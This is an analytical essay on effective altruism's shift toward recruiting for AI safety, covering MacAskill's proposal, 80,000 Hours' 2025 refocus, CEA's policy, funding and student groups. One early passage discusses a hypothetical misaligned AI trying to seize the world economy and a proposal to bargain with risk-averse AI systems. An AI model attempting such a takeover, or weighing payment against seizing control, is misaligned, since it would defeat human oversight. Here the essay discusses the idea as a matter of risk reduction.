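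MacAskill concedes that the new causes have low *absorptive capacity*, meaning that they cannot yet make good use of many people. Money is unlikely to be the main reason, since employing 345 people at $150,000 each would cost about $52 million a year, which is little compared with AI safety funding. A new field is more likely to lack organisations, experienced supervisors and questions clear enough to give a beginner. The first 20 good people in AI welfare could shape the whole subject, while the 300th might struggle to find a job. This is a reason to look for people who can start projects, and to be cautious about directing many students to causes that cannot employ them.

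How quickly that could change depends partly on when large donors give. MacAskill has argued that they should invest most of their money now and give it away during the intelligence explosion. Writing for Manifund, Carol N (2026) reports in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that a draft of his suggested giving about 5% of a donor's current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30–50%, partly because philanthropic funding should grow faster than investments in AI. For a donor with a $10 billion budget, 5% is $500 million and 30–50% is $3–5 billion. Even the smaller sum would pay for many new jobs, but new organisations also need time to learn how to spend money well, so donors who wait until 2030 will have fewer organisations ready to use their money.

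### High takeover risk and short timelines

MacAskill also concedes that his proposal achieves less if AGI is three years away, because that leaves hardly any time to build a field, and that it is weaker if an AI takeover is very likely. Work that improves the world after AGI does good only if people are still in control, so someone who raises their estimate of takeover risk from 10% to 90% should consider such work a ninth as valuable.

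This does not apply equally to all the causes he would add. An agreement on how countries divide the resources of space is useless after an AI takeover, but better AI character might prevent one. MacAskill gave Wiblin the example of a misaligned AI with a 50% chance of seizing the world economy, which he values at roughly a quadrillion dollars. If the AI values every dollar equally, people would have to offer it more than $500 trillion to stop it from trying. But if its developers trained it to be risk-averse, so that it strongly prefers a certain gain to a gamble, it might settle for far less. Similarly, he thinks rebellions are rare in rich democracies because people there have a lot to lose.

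MacAskill suggests training AI systems to have this trait and offering them payment for evidence that they or other systems are misaligned. The proposal faces serious obstacles because no court will enforce a contract with an AI system, and the system may suspect the offer is only a test. A superintelligence certain of winning would also have no reason to bargain, so if the idea works at all, it should work on earlier systems that might lose.

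A recruiter who thinks AI takeover is likely could therefore reject most of MacAskill's list and still look for people to work on AI character. The cause that work is classed under matters less than whether it makes a takeover less likely or only improves the outcome if none happens.

### What the movement would look like

In 2023, more than two years before MacAskill's post, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism described EA's history as a series of waves, adapting an idea of MacAskill's. From about 2010 to 2017, the movement mostly asked people with good incomes to donate, and its flagship cause was global health. From 2017 to 2023, it mostly asked students and young professionals to change careers, and its flagship cause was longtermism. West was not sure another wave had begun, but saw signs of one in the loss of funding and the sudden public interest in AI safety.

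He sketched some possible futures to show how much they could vary.

| Possible future | What EA mainly asks for | Whom it recruits | Flagship cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Votes and campaigning | Voters in the US and Europe | AI regulation |
| Unusual ideas | Research | University students who may become researchers | Digital sentience |
| Return to other causes | Donations | People with middle or high incomes | Animal welfare |

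MacAskill's proposal is closest to the future built on unusual ideas, since both have EA work on problems that other people find too strange. But in West's version of that future, AI safety has become mainstream and left EA, and the people who worked on it have moved on to something else. MacAskill wants to add the strange problems while keeping AI safety. He also rejects the return to other causes as a plan for the whole movement, though he would continue to support those causes.

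West's sketches show that who should join depends on the cause. Research on digital sentience can progress with a few hundred people, while a campaign for AI regulation may need millions of voters, most of whom would never take an EA course. MacAskill's agenda includes both kinds of work. Preventing a concentration of power may eventually need a mass movement, but the shares of curricula and members he proposes do not provide for one. West also expected money to be short in the new period, but the shortage had ended by 2026.

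Nick Laing's comment on MacAskill's post concerned practical achievements, which are a difficulty for the proposal. A donor can count bednets, but years may pass before anyone knows whether a paper on AI rights did any good. Some of the work does have results that people could check. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to let civil servants in sensitive jobs use the best AI models, which they could not easily do in 2025. They also want AI companies to specify what their systems will do when a leader's orders conflict with the constitution. A group that recruited for these aims could tell within a few years whether it had achieved them, but it would still have to ask whether achieving them had made a disaster less likely.

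Charlie Guthmann raised the matter of organising in a comment. Nobody in EA can order 15% of its members into new causes or reserve half of its online debate for them. Course writers can change a syllabus in a month, but the share of people working on AI welfare depends on funders paying for jobs, founders creating organisations to offer them, and advisers being willing to recommend a career in a field that barely exists.

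## What 80,000 Hours, funders and student groups did

80,000 Hours is EA's best-known careers adviser, so its choice of causes affects what many newcomers hear first. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus its "proactive effort" on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Seven months earlier, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had promised to keep promoting EA's principles ahead of any single cause. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of both organisations.

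### The shift at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but its effort on AI had varied over time and between programmes. Many staff already thought AI should come first. The leadership now wanted every programme to act on that view, and gave three reasons. AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people could still shape them. And 80,000 Hours thought it could help many more people do so.

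The post gave evidence mainly for the first reason, including Metaculus forecasts, Epoch AI's research on the limits to scaling, and the opinions of people inside AI companies. A commenter on the announcement objected that an AI system could satisfy the Metaculus question by passing a few tests without being able to do an office worker's job. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI and said he had cited it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Another commenter, who works on AI full-time, pointed out that although timelines had shortened, it was not obvious that AGI was more dangerous. This criticism is fair, because the post largely assumed the danger while arguing that AGI could arrive soon.

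80,000 Hours has since pushed back its AGI forecast. Its website gave the date as 2030 until January 2026, and now gives it as "within the next decade". In a footnote, the organisation says it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. Its strategy stayed the same, and in May 2026 it still called the dangers of advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin".

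The new strategy affected some programmes much more than others.

| Programme | Before the shift | Plan after March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Covered many problems | Probably no new articles unrelated to AGI |
| Podcast | 12 of 38 episodes in 2024 focused on AI | About 80% of episodes on AI for two years |
| Advising | Already favoured people interested in AI | More calls offered to people who could soon help with AI safety |
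| Job board | Listed jobs in many fields | Still lists them, but with a higher bar and less searching |

80,000 Hours judged new work by how much it would help AI go well, so work on other subjects could qualify. Pandemic preparedness could, for example, because AI may make biological attacks easier. For its job board, 80,000 Hours continued to seek out roles in biosecurity, nuclear security and EA community building, and cut back mainly on global health, animal welfare and climate change. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, said that in health and animal welfare he could rely on groups such as GiveWell to identify good employers.

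The choice was harder for the podcast. At 2024's rate of output, making 80% of episodes about AI would reduce the number on other subjects from 26 a year to about eight. One commenter credited an episode on insects with getting many people interested in insect welfare, and doubted that those people would otherwise have worked on AI. If so, each episode on another subject takes some staff time away from AI but very few recruits. The podcast team later considered publishing three episodes a week. If it can manage that, the 20% of episodes on other subjects would come to about 31 a year, more than in 2024.

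80,000 Hours kept its old articles online, though it warned that it might promote them less, and it still went ahead with the book version of its general career guide. It still calls itself cause-neutral and says that not everyone should work on AI. Koehler, who also wrote the memo defending EA's value for AI work, explained that 80,000 Hours had always needed a proxy for doing good. The proxy used to be career changes that weren't limited to one cause, and now it is getting people to work on AGI.

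### The case for a separate brand

Rockwell, the commenter who mourned the big-tent strategy, accepted that the new AI work was valuable but objected to losing the multi-cause work it would replace. 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years refining its advice and earning trust and a high position in search results. Rockwell wanted 80,000 Hours to put the AI work under a new name and keep at least a small multi-cause service under the old one, because smaller projects could not quickly replace what would be lost.

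Romain, who had translated the career guide into French, found 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that did good. He thought he would have skipped a website about AI or existential risk. The site introduced him to EA, and he later gave the largest share of his donations to AI. This is one person's guess about what he would have done, but his story shows how a multi-cause website can bring people to AI whom an AI-branded one might lose.

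Cody, a member of staff, told Rockwell that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. He said the main decision was how to use the staff, website and connections it already had. The existing site did not convey how urgent the staff thought AI was, and they wanted to be honest with readers about that. Koehler added that a new site would need time to attract readers, and she was leaning towards changing the old one.

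Candour is a good reason for 80,000 Hours to feature AI prominently on its front page. But the organisation had ranked AI first for nine years while still writing about factory farming, so the argument for stopping that coverage rests on limited resources.

Staff were probably a tighter constraint than money. In 2024 80,000 Hours spent $10.4 million and had about 37 full-time staff and contractors, or roughly $280,000 per person. At that rate, a multi-cause team of four would cost about $1.1 million a year, less than the roughly $2 million that 80,000 Hours planned to cut from its marketing budget. But four people would be about a tenth of the 2024 team, and a hiring post in May 2026 called staff capacity one of the organization's biggest bottlenecks.

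One commenter argued that EA needs at least one careers organisation that covers all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Another replied that 80,000 Hours was also the obvious candidate for the strong AI careers organisation that EA needs, so it should take whichever job others would find harder to do in the next few years. The first commenter thought this favoured the multi-cause job, because of the brand 80,000 Hours had built. Staff at 80,000 Hours thought AI was too urgent to leave to a new organisation.

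80,000 Hours kept its name and general branding. People can therefore still take the route Romain took, but founders and donors may wrongly think 80,000 Hours still covers careers in global health. One commenter wanted it to rebrand so that other organisations could see the gap in global health careers advice.

The best-known alternative is Probably Good, which advises on careers in many causes. It received a grant to expand in late 2024, before the shift, and reported about a year and a half later that it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers. It described this as 17-fold growth on its previous evaluation period, which implies an earlier figure of about five. FarmKind, which raises money for charities that fight factory farming, found its first hire through Probably Good. A reader asked how Probably Good separates career changes it caused from those that would have happened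 anyway, which is a problem for every careers service. Even if it caused all 85, it is still small compared with 80,000 Hours, which gave 1,317 advising calls in 2024 alone.

### What followed

80,000 Hours (2025) published a review of 2023 to mid-2025 in September 2025. Staff said the shift seemed to have increased energy and excitement inside the organisation. The web team had published profiles of AI-enabled coups, catastrophic misuse and gradual disempowerment, so the new focus included part of MacAskill's wider agenda as well as AI takeover. Staff cautioned that the review was more positive than it would have been if they had spent longer on it, because problems are harder to write about clearly.

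80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) covers the rest of 2025. As of September 2026, it was the latest report on the organisation's *Organisational reviews* page, although hiring posts from 2026 contain some later figures. Several measures improved after the shift, but most of the changes have another plausible cause.

| Measure | 2024 | Later | What else could explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
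| Staff | About 37 | 50 by early 2026 | A permanent chief executive after a long gap |
| Podcast listening and viewing | 375,000 hours | 560,000 hours a year, at the rate of early 2025 | A move to video that began in late 2024 |
| Headhunting searches | 129 in the year | 187 in one quarter of 2026 | Automation |
| Website visits | 6.6 million | Fewer in 2025 | Less marketing |

80,000 Hours itself attributes the fall in visits mainly to cuts in marketing, and the podcast's growth in 2024 to video. Staff also said in 2026 that the organisation had probably been wrong to grow so slowly in the past, and blamed the slow growth on a very high bar for hiring and several changes of chief executive. So it might have grown after 2024 whichever cause areas it covered.

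The marketing cuts followed an internal study which suggested that advertisements were too expensive a way to reach especially promising people. 80,000 Hours had spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and its newsletter list had grown from 279,000 to 563,000 between 2022 and 2024. Audience size can therefore be a misleading measure of recruitment, whether the message is about AI or EA.

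80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel about AI in July 2025. Its first long film, based on the *AI 2027* scenario, had more than 10 million views by May 2026, and a second had more than three million. These films reached people who might never have read a careers guide. The organisation had decided in mid-2024 to start a video programme, before it shifted its focus to AI, but its new priorities made AI the obvious subject. View counts don't show how many viewers changed jobs, or whether those who did took up safety work or joined a company building AI.

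Headhunting gives better evidence because it ends with somebody taking a job. 80,000 Hours restarted this service in 2023, partly because AI timelines had become shorter and it wanted results sooner. Hiring managers describe the person they need, and staff search a database of people whose careers they know. According to *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (De Santis, 2026), the service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025 and now works with organisations focused on AI. The shift contributed to this result, because automation was one of its aims and the time staff spent on a search fell from at least two hours to as little as five minutes. But in late 2025 the team decided that a few excellent searches for top organisations were more valuable than many good ones, and gave people a larger part in searches again.

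Roughly half the people whom the employers in these searches eventually hired had never been in the database of more than 16,000 candidates. This suggests that AI organisations still need ways to find new people and that headhunting can't replace recruitment. Headhunting does suit very short timelines, since it finds people who can already do the work.

In the review, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found jobs or other openings through its job board in 2024. A later survey of 91 organisations found about 181 placements that 80,000 Hours had not known about, some of which may date from earlier years. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. These organisations also received more weak applicants than in 2024. Since the board still lists jobs in other fields, a rise in total placements is little evidence that more people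 are going into AI.

More than 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they significantly changed their career plans because of it and expect to do more good as a result. This figure, the largest, is even less useful for judging the shift because it covers the organisation's whole history, most of which came before 2025.

To judge the shift, someone would have to compare career changes into AI and into other causes before and after March 2025, and follow the people involved for several years. The comparison should also include people who looked at the new website and left. Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, listed three ways the shift could be a mistake: it could put off part of the audience, rest on a wrong estimate of the danger, or damage the community that supplies future recruits. Only the loss of audience would show up quickly in the organisation's own figures. Whether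 the estimate was wrong depends on how AI develops, and damage to the community could take years to notice.

### Open Philanthropy's two kinds of grant

Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy, once responsible for growing the longtermist EA community, became the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team. The new name refers to the dangers the team wants to reduce rather than to a community and its philosophy, so it better fits work such as a biosecurity course for people who have never heard of longtermism.

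The team, though named after catastrophic risks, continued to fund EA. In August 2024 Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive, wrote that it provided most of the money for CEA, which promotes EA's principles ahead of any one cause.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has also supported more specialised and more general careers services. It is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and had given it over $20 million by 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *80,000 Hours*. One of its grants allowed Probably Good to expand, and another funded High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people find impactful work, for two more years. High Impact Professionals ran all its 2025 programmes with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff.

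These grants show that one funder can support both kinds of recruitment, but its support for AI is much larger. CEA's operating budget in 2025 was $21.8 million, about 2% of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving has promised for AI safety in 2026. The $1 billion pays for research as well as recruitment, so the two sums are not directly comparable as recruitment budgets. Still, a small change in the funder's view of EA could greatly affect CEA while making little difference to AI safety.

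A funder's purpose can narrow an organisation's work even when the funder doesn't ask for that. Robinson said he would probably feel it was wrong to spend the risk team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. To be funded again, CEA also had to show progress on measures its funder cared about. Robinson hoped to find a wider range of donors, but expected those interested in other causes to be less willing to pay for community building.

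### CEA's principles-first policy

CEA's board had considered other directions while it was looking for a new chief executive, so Robinson's policy was a choice and not just a habit. In his 2024 post he named four principles:

- **Scope sensitivity.** Saving a thousand lives matters far more than saving ten.
- **Scout mindset.** People should try to find out what is true, even when it counts against their own ideas.
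- **Impartiality.** Help should go to those who need it most, whether or not they are nearby or similar to the helper.
- **Recognition of tradeoffs.** Time and money are limited, so people have to set priorities.

Robinson had three main reasons for promoting these principles. First, some people start by asking how to do more good with their careers and may never notice a campaign about a single cause. Second, people who share the principles can change priorities as they learn more. Third, a movement with several causes brings together people who would not otherwise meet. For example, AI safety campaigners have asked experienced animal advocates how to persuade companies to adopt voluntary standards.

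His own career illustrates the first reason. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson then joined Open Philanthropy because he liked its search for the most effective ways to give, and worked on health and farm animals. He thought AI safety was a fantasy of privileged people in the technology industry, but changed his mind after many hours of conversation with colleagues who disagreed with him about AI but shared his principles, and who were often vegans giving 10% of their income to the poor. He points out that other people may instead find a single cause more appealing than abstract principles.

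Robinson took three arguments against his policy seriously: a scandal in one part of a connected movement can hurt the others, some members take the idea of maximising good too far, and an organisation with one cause can build more expertise. He was not confident that either approach was much better, and wanted some organisations to try each.

CEA's principles-first approach allows it to give some causes more attention than others. At its main conferences in 2023, a third of the content on the three largest stages dealt with subjects that cut across causes, such as how to compare them, and the rest was about particular causes.

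| Subject | Share of cause-specific content | Approximate share of all main-stage content |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 64% | 43% |
| Global health and development | 21% | 14% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | 10% |

CEA's introductory course was more balanced. The first three weeks used examples from global health and animal welfare, and the next three covered longtermism, risks from AI and the idea that this may be the most important century. The last weeks dealt with less common causes, thinking for oneself and putting the ideas into practice.

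Robinson gave three explanations for the emphasis on existential risk: the views of CEA's staff, its funding, and its deference to people who have thought a lot about causes. He saw a danger in this deference. CEA could ask a meeting of EA leaders about priorities, conclude from their answers that existential risk deserves more attention, and then invite more existential-risk specialists to the next meeting. Support for prioritizing existential risk would seem to grow with each meeting, even if nobody had learned anything new.

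Robinson and his chief of staff reported in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) that the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025 at every level of involvement, from casual readers to committed participants. The target had been 7.5–10%, and numbers had fallen moderately in the previous two years. CEA ran nine EA Summits instead of three, held its largest EA Global conference without lowering the admission standard, and started a four-day online course for people changing careers.

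Spending on comparable activities rose by only 0.4%, although core staff grew from 42 to 66. Thirteen of the new staff transferred from related organisations. CEA's growth goal for 2026 is lower, at 10–15%, because it wants to prepare its programmes for much faster growth from 2027.

These figures show that an organisation can present EA as a question and still attract more people, but not that principles attract people better than AI does. Interest in AI was rising too, and someone may attend an EA conference mainly to meet AI safety researchers. Some of the growth also came from programmes that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took over, such as an EA opportunities board. In *CEA is growing again*, CEA acknowledges gaps in how it models its growth.

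### What members want

The 2024 EA Survey asked respondents to divide EA's resources among causes and, in a separate question, to rate how high a priority each cause should be. They could give several causes the same rating. About 70% rated AI risk at or near top priority, and about 70% did the same for global health, so at least 40% must have rated both that highly. Many members therefore support both causes rather than siding with one against the other.

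Respondents wanted, on average, 35% of resources to go to longtermist causes. Existential risk took up a much larger share of the cause-specific content at CEA's 2023 conferences. The comparison is rough, because one figure measures resources and the other conference content, and they are from different years, but CEA clearly gives existential risk more weight than the average respondent does. Robinson rejects the idea that CEA should copy members' priorities, because he regards the community as CEA's team and not its customers, and because some members have thought about causes much more than others.

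A commenter on the 80,000 Hours announcement cited another EA Survey finding, that about 30% of members would not have become involved if EA had not focused on their top cause. If the same share holds among the 65% who did not call AI a top priority, a movement devoted to AI would have missed about a fifth of EA's current members. The 30% figure is second-hand and relies on people's guesses about what they would have done. It also leaves out anyone who would have joined a movement about AI but found EA unappealing.

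### Student groups

Campus groups can't divide the work among themselves as easily as careers organisations can. A student who dislikes the advice from 80,000 Hours can go to another website, but a university may have only one or two people willing to run a group. One commenter on the announcement similarly argued that university groups are close to natural monopolies and so have a stronger duty to serve people with different priorities.

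MacAskill's claim that AI safety groups have replaced too many EA groups is an impression. Testing it would require knowing who ran each group, what they did next and who paid them, because the same count of groups can have different explanations. Suppose that 20 universities had EA groups in 2022, and that 15 still have them and 12 have AI safety groups. The AI safety groups may have taken the organisers from the five EA groups that closed. Or those five may have closed because their organisers graduated, and all 12 AI safety groups may have started at universities that kept their EA groups.

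CEA's report gives a little evidence from the other direction. In 2025 CEA revived several groups at the universities in its pilot programme, including Stanford. These groups must have been inactive or very weak before, which fits MacAskill's account, but the damage FTX did to EA's reputation could also explain their weakness. Their revival shows that a campus group can come back if somebody gives it attention. CEA says it funds and advises hundreds of EA groups around the world, so EA has not disappeared from campuses.

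Organisers at the University of Chicago said that at the end of their introductory course, they used to ask everyone to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours. They had already become uncomfortable with this because they were describing the service as suitable for all EA careers while knowing that it leaned towards AI. After the announcement, one of them expected to stop sending students there and did not yet know where to send them instead. A former organiser thought the loss would hurt, because the prospect of personal advice encouraged students to plan their careers seriously.

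Other groups may find this easier. An organiser elsewhere said their group had made individual career conversations a compulsory part of its course, using a worksheet adapted from 80,000 Hours. That works if organisers have time and know something about careers. The organiser admitted they were most helpful with EA's usual causes and general questions about university. This approach also moves work from paid specialists to student volunteers, who then have less time for recruiting.

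### Who pays for the broad part

These cases support dividing the work, with some organisations recruiting for AI and others helping people compare causes. 80,000 Hours could specialise with less harm to EA because CEA still ran courses and conferences and Probably Good already had a grant. CEA's chief of staff agreed that reducing AI risk was critically important and saw opportunities for the EA community, including CEA, to fill some of the gaps, but did not commit CEA to filling them. Neither 80,000 Hours nor CEA had to persuade the other to change its strategy.

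But the arrangement depends heavily on one funder. If Coefficient Giving decided that EA no longer helped enough with catastrophic risks, CEA could lose most of its income, and the smaller multi-cause advisers might lose theirs too. CEA is trying to reduce this danger. In July 2025 it merged with EA Funds, which collects donations and makes grants in several causes. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years together, so some donors will pay for causes other than AI. But that money goes to animal charities, not to the courses where a student might first hear about them.

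Dividing the work can also leave unintended gaps. 80,000 Hours now does little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and its old articles will gradually go out of date. Animal Advocacy Careers covers one of the missing fields and Probably Good covers several, but the announcement suggested that someone start a service for biosecurity and nuclear security careers that do not involve AI. The service will need advisers who know those fields and a donor willing to fund it for several years.

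## Honesty towards newcomers, fair representation and the cost of reversal

A student group can send many people into AI safety and still mislead them about what they are joining. A former president of Columbia University's EA group described something close to this in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), which he wrote after resigning. Three months after getting involved, he travelled to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for longtermist organisers, where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue, and went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritised AI safety. Months later, after rereading some criticisms of EA, he concluded that he had been "duped".

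By then he was recruiting others. In the last week of an introductory course, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two picked AI safety, although they had no background in AI, and he spent his time urging them to apply for conferences, workshops and further courses. He did not follow up with the other three, who had picked global health or climate change.

Selective follow-up can change a group even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 students finish such courses and 40 favour AI, the same share as in his class. If half of those 40 stay involved but only a sixth of the other 60 do, the group has 20 members who favour AI and 10 who don't. The next organisers will probably come from the 20. He described the groups he knew best as "factories" for people who care about existential risk.

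His evidence comes mostly from Columbia and from conversations with organisers at other selective US universities. He also suspected that he was overestimating how much tutors influence students, because people who get deeply involved may already have had similar views. But he did know whom he had helped after the course.

Some people who enter through donations have a similar experience. One donor who came to EA through global poverty soon heard that the good they had done was pointless in the grand scheme of things. Another member came for GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept longtermism, but never felt deceived because they could still support those charities. Members who stay are more likely to tell the second kind of story, so nobody knows how common the first is.

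### Honest advice and open advice

In a comment on 80,000 Hours' 2025 announcement, Nick Laing said that sending students there for general careers advice would now feel like "a bit of a bait and switch", because its advice could only lead to AI. Nanda thought the announcement had made things more honest. If 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice should lead, he wanted it to say so and let people make informed decisions.

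Laing and Nanda both object to giving AI advice under a general label. An organisation can fix that by changing the label or broadening the advice, and honesty alone doesn't favour either option.

Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that an adviser can have strong views and still give open advice. Most therapists try not to impose their opinions on clients, and nobody calls them dishonest for it. He described a range of approaches, from counselling centred on the client to recruiting for a cause. 80,000 Hours had never been close to the counselling end, since it would not have helped someone pursue a career in opera, but he thought the announcement moved it further towards recruiting. Jason's point is a good reason to think that staff who put AI first can be sincerely open, provided they give real help to a student who chooses something else, which the Columbia organiser failed to do.

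For a group that recruits people to AI safety, honesty mostly means saying so on the poster and telling students where they can learn about other causes. It also means telling them why the organisers care about AI safety. In *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025), Matt Reardon complains that a reading in BlueDot's AI safety course discusses discrimination, copyright infringement and faults in self-driving cars before the dangers he considers serious. He had met several people who finished the course and seemed not to know that anyone worried about existential risk. An organiser who fears extinction but recruits people by talking about copyright hides as much as one who recruits them by talking about malaria.

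A group that advertises many causes has more to do. Its organisers should tell students which cause they favour, give equal help to those who disagree, and count a good career in global health as a success. The last may be the hardest, because organisers who have to show results will be tempted to count new AI safety researchers. In a comment on the Columbia post, MacAskill observed that these are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply about the most pressing problems and reached their own conclusions.

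Mentioning AI early may not put many people off. An organiser at Georgia Tech introduced the EA group by listing existential risks, including advanced AI, alongside global poverty and animal welfare, and reported that students still happily joined the mailing list. Treating causes equally could require a bigger sacrifice. The Columbia organiser said he would accept a smaller group, and would not give up good reasoning to get more excellent AI safety researchers. Someone who expects AGI in five years may find that sacrifice too great, but can avoid it by running a group that is openly about AI safety.

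### Whose priorities an event should reflect

The first version of the *EA Handbook 2.0*, a collection of introductory readings, had three chapters on AI and one on each of the other causes, although members gave global poverty at least as much priority as AI. People complained about this, and made similar complaints about EA Global conferences.

One argument for following members' priorities is that an event held in EA's name draws on a reputation that all of them helped to build. Another is that newcomers treat the programme as a description of the movement. Someone who attends one conference dominated by AI may conclude that EA has little money or work for anything else, and leave. People in global health can leave particularly easily because they have many other places to go. EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development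 assistance for health.

One person who worked on global health asked the organisers of a conference in Boston whether it would be worth attending. The organisers expected about 10% of attendees to focus on global health and wanted about 15% of the content to cover it. That was enough for this person, who would have hesitated if half as many attendees had focused on global health. If others feel the same, a modest fall in the number of global health attendees could lead many of the rest to stay away, even though nobody has told them to.

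The opposing argument is that a cause's importance doesn't depend on how many members favour it. An organiser who thinks AI could kill everyone has a good reason to give it more time than its share of support in a poll. Staff may also produce poor material about causes they don't consider important. In the late 2010s, there was another reason to give AI safety space at EA conferences, because it had few conferences of its own, while development economists and animal advocates could meet elsewhere. That reason is weaker now that AI safety has its own institutions.

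Neither standard provides independent evidence of what matters. Members' priorities depend on whom the movement recruited earlier, and organisers' judgement depends on whom they consult, as Robinson recognised when he described CEA's deference to EA leaders. A survey can still show that a programme differs from what members want, and organisers can then explain why.

One member suggested that causes need not compete for time at the same events. Separate conferences on AI safety and animal advocacy already existed, as did online groups for particular causes with dozens or hundreds of members, but many people in EA did not know about them. EA could also send delegations to other movements' conferences. This approach would help people who already know what they care about, because a retreat for animal advocates takes no stage time from AI. It would help newcomers less, because they see the introductory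 course or the opening talk before they know where else to look.

Courses for newcomers can separate describing EA from arguing about it. A tutor can spend three weeks making the case for prioritising AI and still tell students that EA members rate global health about as highly. Students then know that the emphasis is the tutor's judgement, and that they can disagree without being unusual.

### Reardon's warning and Koehler's reply

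Reardon also worried about what recruiting for AI safety does to the recruiters. He accepted that AI safety organisations may need to drop the EA label and talk less about morality to find allies. But he feared that people who compromise now to gain influence, planning to use it later against existential risk, may forget why they wanted it. He compared them to a politician who starts as an idealist and ends up voting out of loyalty to the team.

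Reardon's essay begins at a retreat of about 25 people where only three or four were vegan or vegetarian, and where the audience reacted to a talk on earning to give as strangers might have. He would have expected about 70% to be vegetarian at the retreats he remembered from before 2023. Reardon labels the story as fictionalised, so it illustrates his worry but is not evidence for it.

A reader's reply described three ways the drift could happen. People may keep gathering influence and never decide it is time to use it. Their values may shift a little with each compromise, or their organisation's values may shift with each new employee. Or they may move from effective altruist circles, where reducing existential risk could earn them status, to places where people admire other things, and keep seeking status there. The reader guessed that the third was the most common but had no real idea.

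Reardon's remedy was for people in AI safety to look regularly at factory farming and at children dying of disease, and explain why their own project matters more. This would be a useful test for someone whose project has drifted into reducing paperwork for software developers. But it requires knowing something about other causes, and many recruits to a focused movement never will.

He called 80,000 Hours' new strategy perhaps the clearest example of the trend, because the organisation seemed to be saying that it had finished comparing causes. Koehler shared several of his worries but thought he had misread the strategy. She replied that getting people to work on AGI was only a new intermediate goal, of the kind every organisation needs, and that the final goal was still to do as much good as possible.

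She gave two examples of what this meant in practice. An internal plan for the website was meant to improve readers' awareness of transformative AI, their use of EA's ideas and their career position, even though pursuing all three would complicate the site and lose some readers. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, had also recently spent several weeks comparing problems such as AI-enabled coups, the treatment of digital minds and misalignment.

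Koehler is right that choosing an intermediate goal doesn't betray the final one, and her examples show that staff were still thinking about priorities. But they were comparing problems within AI, and Reardon was asking how AI compared with everything else. Mistakes are also easier to notice under some intermediate goals than others. When 80,000 Hours counted career changes in any cause, persuading a reader to move from AI to animal welfare could count as a success, whereas under a goal limited to AGI it looks like a loss. Koehler said she would love to see more research comparing causes, but someone has to do it, and staff who spend their days on AI are less likely to notice if AI stops being the best choice.

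### The cost of changing back

*Option value* is the value of being able to change course later. It is high when a decision is hard to undo and new information could show it was wrong. Recruiting mainly for AI safety could be such a decision if AI progress slows or the danger turns out smaller than it seemed.

Commenting on the 80,000 Hours announcement, Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to the organisation's credibility if AI levelled off at "impressive but clearly non-transformative capabilities". Koehler replied that its reputation might suffer, but that slow progress would probably be better for the world and that she would still feel good about having expressed its uncertain views. Siebe Rozendal thought people often forgot that 80,000 Hours and EA would gain a reputation for identifying a huge problem early if the warnings proved correct.

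Some of what 80,000 Hours built would be easy to recover. It kept its old articles online, and Koehler said she had no plans to remove links to the EA Forum or stop telling newsletter readers about EA conferences. She did guess that the shift would slightly reduce how many people 80,000 Hours brought into EA. Expertise in other fields and the trust of people who work in them would take longer to rebuild, and the habit of comparing causes may be even harder to restore. Reardon asked whether people who had stopped thinking about first principles could easily start again in five years, and whether their new colleagues would want to.

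One reader proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to its broader work if its short timelines proved wrong. The organisation could set a threshold for 2030, such as a level of AI investment or a benchmark score, and leave what the reader called "emergency AGI response mode" if AI fell short of it. The reader thought this would reassure members who care about other causes that AI safety could not permanently take over EA.

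80,000 Hours had already said that it would have "a reasonably high threshold" for changing its overall approach and that it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. It has since pushed back its AGI forecast without changing the strategy. That may be reasonable, since there is still a lot to do if AGI takes ten years, but without published conditions for a change, readers cannot tell how much later the forecast would have to be before the strategy changed.

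The proposed conditions cover only the pace of AI. In his comment on the Columbia post, MacAskill listed other developments that would leave EA with a lot to do: AI safety could attract so much attention that it is no longer neglected, or the argument for it could turn out to be wrong in important ways. A fuller set of conditions might look like this, with the first row taken from the reader's proposal.

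| Reason to return | Possible sign |
|---|---|
| AI progress slows | Investment falls below a stated level, or models miss a stated benchmark by 2030 |
| AI safety is no longer neglected | Employers fill good jobs easily without help from 80,000 Hours |
| The danger is smaller than it seemed | Safety methods keep working on much more capable systems, and worried researchers lower their estimates |
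| The focus isn't working | Fewer people move into useful AI work than before the shift |

Any of these signs could be misleading. Investment might fall because training became cheaper, and a model could miss a benchmark while becoming more dangerous in other ways. Having a sign trigger a public review would therefore be safer than an automatic return. Writing down the conditions would take staff a few days and delay little work on AI, so short timelines are a weak reason not to do it.

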